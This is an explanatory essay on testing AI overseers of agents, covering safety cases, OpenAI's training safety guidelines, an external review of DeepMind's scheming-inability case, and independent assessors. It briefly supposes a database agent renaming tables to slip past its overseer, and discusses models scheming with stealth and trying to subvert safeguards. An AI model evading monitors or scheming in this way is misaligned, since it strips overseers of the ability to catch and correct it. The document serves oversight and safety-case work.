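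An overseer should be tested again after certain changes even if nothing has gone wrong, for example when it gets a new model or prompt, when the company reorganises its software, or when a new agent is added. A new agent is easy to forget because the overseer itself stays the same. In late 2026 OpenAI's leaders proposed a comparable rule for the whole industry, under which companies would have to prove their safeguards are adequate each time a model is about to cross a set level of capability. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that the first such level would focus on whether people can still monitor the models, since OpenAI has found that monitoring gets harder as capabilities grow. The proposal leaves open who would enforce it. It would define the levels mainly by how well a model predicts text, a measure that OpenAI's chief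 scientist admits is hard to compare between companies.

A blocked attempt can also be a reason to retest the overseer. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, argues that a model's attempt to do something forbidden should count as an incident even if a safeguard stops it. Suppose the database agent renames tables to get them past the overseer, and the overseer blocks it. The overseer's miss rate was measured with an agent that wasn't trying to fool it, so the company needs new tests.

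Withdrawing a power does not undo what the overseer has done with it. The company needs a list of everything the overseer approved since its last good test, and it should check the irreversible actions first. There is more to correct if the overseer scored another system's work, because its mistakes are now part of that system's training. OpenAI recommends that developers be able to find every later use of a misaligned model, including its use to grade other models or produce training data, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*.

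### Safety cases

Someone has to weigh the test results together and decide how much authority to give the overseer. In industries such as aviation and nuclear power, engineers make this kind of decision using a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. A safety case for an overseer would specify the harm at issue, the overseer's power, the tests, the conditions under which the tests are valid, and the fallback if they are not.

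In September 2026 OpenAI published guidelines for a similar document. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls for structured safety documentation before any reinforcement learning run of a leading model may continue. OpenAI says it is still working towards full safety cases, and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous for AI as for aircraft. The guidelines cover only this kind of training, not the use of the finished models, but their decision rules would also suit an overseer. 卜 lists the main rules in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*.

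- Someone outside the training team writes a dissent, which looks for holes in the argument and gives an independent estimate of the risk. The team has to reply.
- Several senior people review the case, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, and each of them can veto the run.
- If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert within a set time, the run pauses automatically.
- If someone finds a problem that could invalidate the argument, such as a new security hole, a plan to pause all the affected runs takes effect.
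- Auditors get enough access to check whether the argument is true.

thezvi thinks that full adoption would be a great improvement on current practice, but doubts that it would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. All the people with a veto also work for the company that wants the run to continue.

An outside review of an earlier safety case shows what insiders can overlook. In 2025 Google DeepMind argued publicly that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro was not capable of causing severe harm by scheming. It reasoned that a model would need both the stealth of the most skilled people and a basic awareness of its own situation to cause such harm, and that tests indicated Gemini lacked these abilities. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, spent about four person-months looking for weaknesses in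 this argument.

The reviewers found the most important problem for AI oversight in the first part of Google DeepMind's safety case. That part assumed that people under a company's ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, so a model under comparable oversight would need exceptional stealth to do so. Google DeepMind described its evidence for this as threat modelling and examples, but the reviewers found only a short passage about how well companies have supervised their employees in the past, which they considered "an intuitive analogy". The safety case also did not explain what the oversight consisted of in practice.

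The reviewers then gave two counterexamples. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In August 2012 a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million. In both cases ordinary checks let a harmful change through without anyone having to hide it. Google DeepMind could answer that these were accidents and its argument concerned sabotage, but a reviewer who approves a faulty update by mistake might also approve one that someone had made faulty on purpose.

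The reviewers judged the test results more favourably, finding moderate support for the claim that Gemini did badly on the particular stealth tests but only weak support for the claim that it lacked such stealth in real use. They had little contact with Google DeepMind and could not tell whether the company had used the document for a real decision or meant it as research. They also set out to show that the system was unsafe, which is a normal method in safety engineering but not a neutral one.

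A safety case for the database company's agent could easily have the same gap. If it states that the agent is safe because an overseer checks its commands, the argument depends on the overseer's miss rate, which someone has to measure under working conditions. The same applies to a human overseer, since Anthropic's paid testers let most of the planted dangerous commands through.

The final decision about an overseer's authority should not belong to the overseer, which would be judging its own competence, or only to the team that wants to use it. Outsiders can help if they get enough access. In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. One claim Apollo Research will examine is that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind an attempt to subvert its safeguards, which tests the oversight itself. Apollo Research will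 publish its conclusions, and OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information but not findings that are merely unfavourable. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a post on the blog thezvi, welcomes the choice of assessors but points out that they will not have the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.
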